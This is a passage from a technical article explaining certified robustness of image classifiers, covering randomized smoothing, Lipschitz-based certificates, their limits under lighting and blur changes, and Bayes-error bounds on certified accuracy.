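The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness assumes that the data have a similar property, isoperimetry. In the example with the curved boundary, noise lowers the average score from R to about R − σ√d, but individual scores differ from that average by only about 0.7σ. In general, noise can shift the average by up to about Lσ√d, while the scores scatter around it by at most about Lσ.

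When a network's Lipschitz constant is known, 100 noisy copies of a photograph can be enough to show that noise will rarely change its label. Suppose a two-class network has a single score with Lipschitz constant 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 12 grey levels, or 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the scores of 100 noisy copies estimates the true average with a standard error of at most about 0.005. If the estimate is 0.2, the chance that another noisy copy gets a different label is below about 1 in 2,400, even after subtracting three standard errors from the estimate. Without the Lipschitz constant, 100 copies that all keep their label would only show, with 95% confidence, that this chance is below 3%.

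This calculation applies to noise vectors much longer than the certified radius, but only to noise of the tested kind. With several classes, the gap between two scores of a 1-Lipschitz network has Lipschitz constant √2, and one has to add up the chances that the noise changes the prediction to each rival class.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a majority vote over noisy copies, reverses the formula for the linear classifier. There, a noisy copy keeps its label with probability p = Φ(r/σ), so measuring p reveals the distance to the boundary:

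r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

In smoothing, an ordinary network, called the base network, labels noisy copies of the input, and p is the share that receive the winning label. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for two classes, σ·Φ⁻¹(p) is a certified radius for the smoothed classifier with any base network.

Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The noisy copies move with it, and some land where the base network gives the other label. For a given p, the attacker gains the most votes if all the wrong answers lie as far as possible in the direction of δ. The boundary between right and wrong answers is then a flat surface perpendicular to δ, so the worst possible base network is a linear classifier. Its share of correct votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

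The radius for several classes follows from the margin bound. Let p_c(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the base network assigns to class c, and use Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) as the score of that class. By the argument about the worst case, each of these scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A step δ can lower the winner's score by ‖δ‖/σ and raise a rival's by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. Dividing the gap between the winner A and its closest rival B by 2/σ gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved:

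R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25, vote shares of 99% and 1% give a radius of 0.58, and shares of 90% and 10% give 0.32. No larger radius can be certified from these shares alone. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant of the scores, but it also obscures the photograph and makes the vote closer.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | σ | σ in grey levels | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
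|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 128 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 128 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 255 | 44% | 12% |

On a 224 × 224 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. Yet the majority vote over copies with this noise classified 67% of the photographs correctly. A network can therefore extract a lot of information from images that lie far outside any certified radius.

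At radius 1, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the certified robust accuracy to 45%, about twice the 22.4% of the largest LipNeXt network. But LipNeXt's guarantees are certain, while smoothing's have a small chance of being wrong because it estimates the vote shares by sampling. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image with an error probability of 0.1% takes 100,000 extra passes through the network. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the true share could be as low as about 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Because smoothing needs so much computation, ImageNet studies of it often certify only 500 of the 50,000 validation images, whereas LiResNet can certify all of them in less than a minute.

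No certificate is necessary for random noise at level σ, because p_A is already the probability that the base network gives the winning label to a noisy copy. The radius R instead measures how far an attacker can move the image before the smoothed classifier might change its label.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images tolerate stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 56 × 56 version in which independent noise is a quarter as strong. A change that looks the same in both versions is four times as long in the larger one, so the same certified radius is a weaker guarantee for a larger image.

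### Blur, brightness and weather

The argument about random noise assumes that errors in different pixels are independent, but fog, blur and changes in lighting alter many pixels together. Suppose a linear classifier separates bright photographs from dark ones by their average pixel value. If every value in a 224 × 224 photograph rises by one grey level, the image moves by 1.52 in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. Independent noise of one grey level has the same length but moves the image by only about 0.004 in that direction.

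Brightening every pixel of an ImageNet image by one grey level moves it outside a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, the same change has length 0.22, which exceeds a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Certificates at the usual radii therefore cannot cover ordinary changes in lighting, or larger changes such as fog.

A network with large certified radii may still handle such changes better than an ordinary one, but this needs separate tests. Hu and colleagues measured LipNeXt's clean and certified accuracy but did not test it on blur, weather or sensor noise. A certificate covers every disturbance within its radius, whereas such tests, as Brau and colleagues point out, give no guarantee about disturbances that nobody has tried.

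### Photographs with more than one plausible label

Some photographs don't contain enough information to determine the label. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) show a picture that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. If 70% of such pictures show cats, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes error.

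Requiring robustness can raise the minimum error further, even if every input has a definite label. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with negative numbers in class A and positive ones in class B. A boundary at 0 classifies every input correctly, but the tenth of the inputs within 0.1 of it are not robust at radius 0.1. If those count as errors, the error is 10%, and no other boundary gives a lower one.

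Zhang and Sun analyse this effect by moving every input at random within the allowed distance while keeping its label. This blurs the classes into each other, and they prove that the blurring never lowers the Bayes error. An attacker can always do at least as much damage as a random move, so no classifier's robust error can be below the Bayes error of the blurred data. On Moons, an artificial dataset with a known distribution, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, another artificial dataset, the error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

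They also calculate a stricter limit, which counts every blurred input close to the new boundary as an error:

| Dataset | Allowed change (ℓ∞) | Calculated limit on certified robust accuracy | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 62.84% |

The CIFAR-10 limit is unproven, though it would explain why progress has been slow. For the numbers from −1 to 1, the stricter formula gives the correct minimum error of 10%. But suppose class A runs from −1.1 to −0.1 and class B from 0.1 to 1.1. A boundary at 0 classifies every input correctly and is at least 0.1 from each, so the minimum robust error at that radius is zero. The formula still gives 2.5%, because blurring moves some inputs into the gap and the formula then requires robustness there too.

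The limit also depends on how one estimates the distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which replaces each known image with a small cloud of probability. In 3,072 dimensions, the overlap between the classes depends heavily on the width of these clouds. The images themselves are well separated. Yang and colleagues measured a minimum distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 classes, which is 27 times the allowed change of 2/255.

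Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. They cite an experiment in which human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. This is evidence that some images are ambiguous, but annotators may also disagree because they make mistakes, so the experiment doesn't establish how large the Bayes error is.

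Results from smoothing also come close to the calculated limit. On CIFAR-10, a change of at most 2/255 per value has a Euclidean length of at most 0.435. With extra training data, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reports a certified robust accuracy of 81% at a radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. Since 0.435 is less than 0.5, the certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 per value is at least 63%, and a network tuned for a radius of 0.435 might well exceed 67.49%.

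Ambiguous labels are probably a greater problem on ImageNet, where many photographs contain several objects but have only one label. Hu and colleagues name both this and mislabelled images as obstacles to robust classification. They trained networks on between 100 and 1,000 of the ImageNet classes. Going from 100 to all 1,000 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%. For networks trained to be robust at radius 1, both clean and certified accuracy fell by about 30%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of ambiguous labels from the difficulty of keeping more classes apart.

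For random pixel noise, it may be enough that most nearby images keep the label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, study this weaker requirement, which allows a share κ of the neighbours to get a different label, and prove that the highest possible accuracy rises as κ grows. The best classifier under this requirement gives each input the most common label in its neighbourhood, similar to the vote in randomized smoothing. With this classifier, every input that meets the requirement also has a smaller neighbourhood in which the label never changes.
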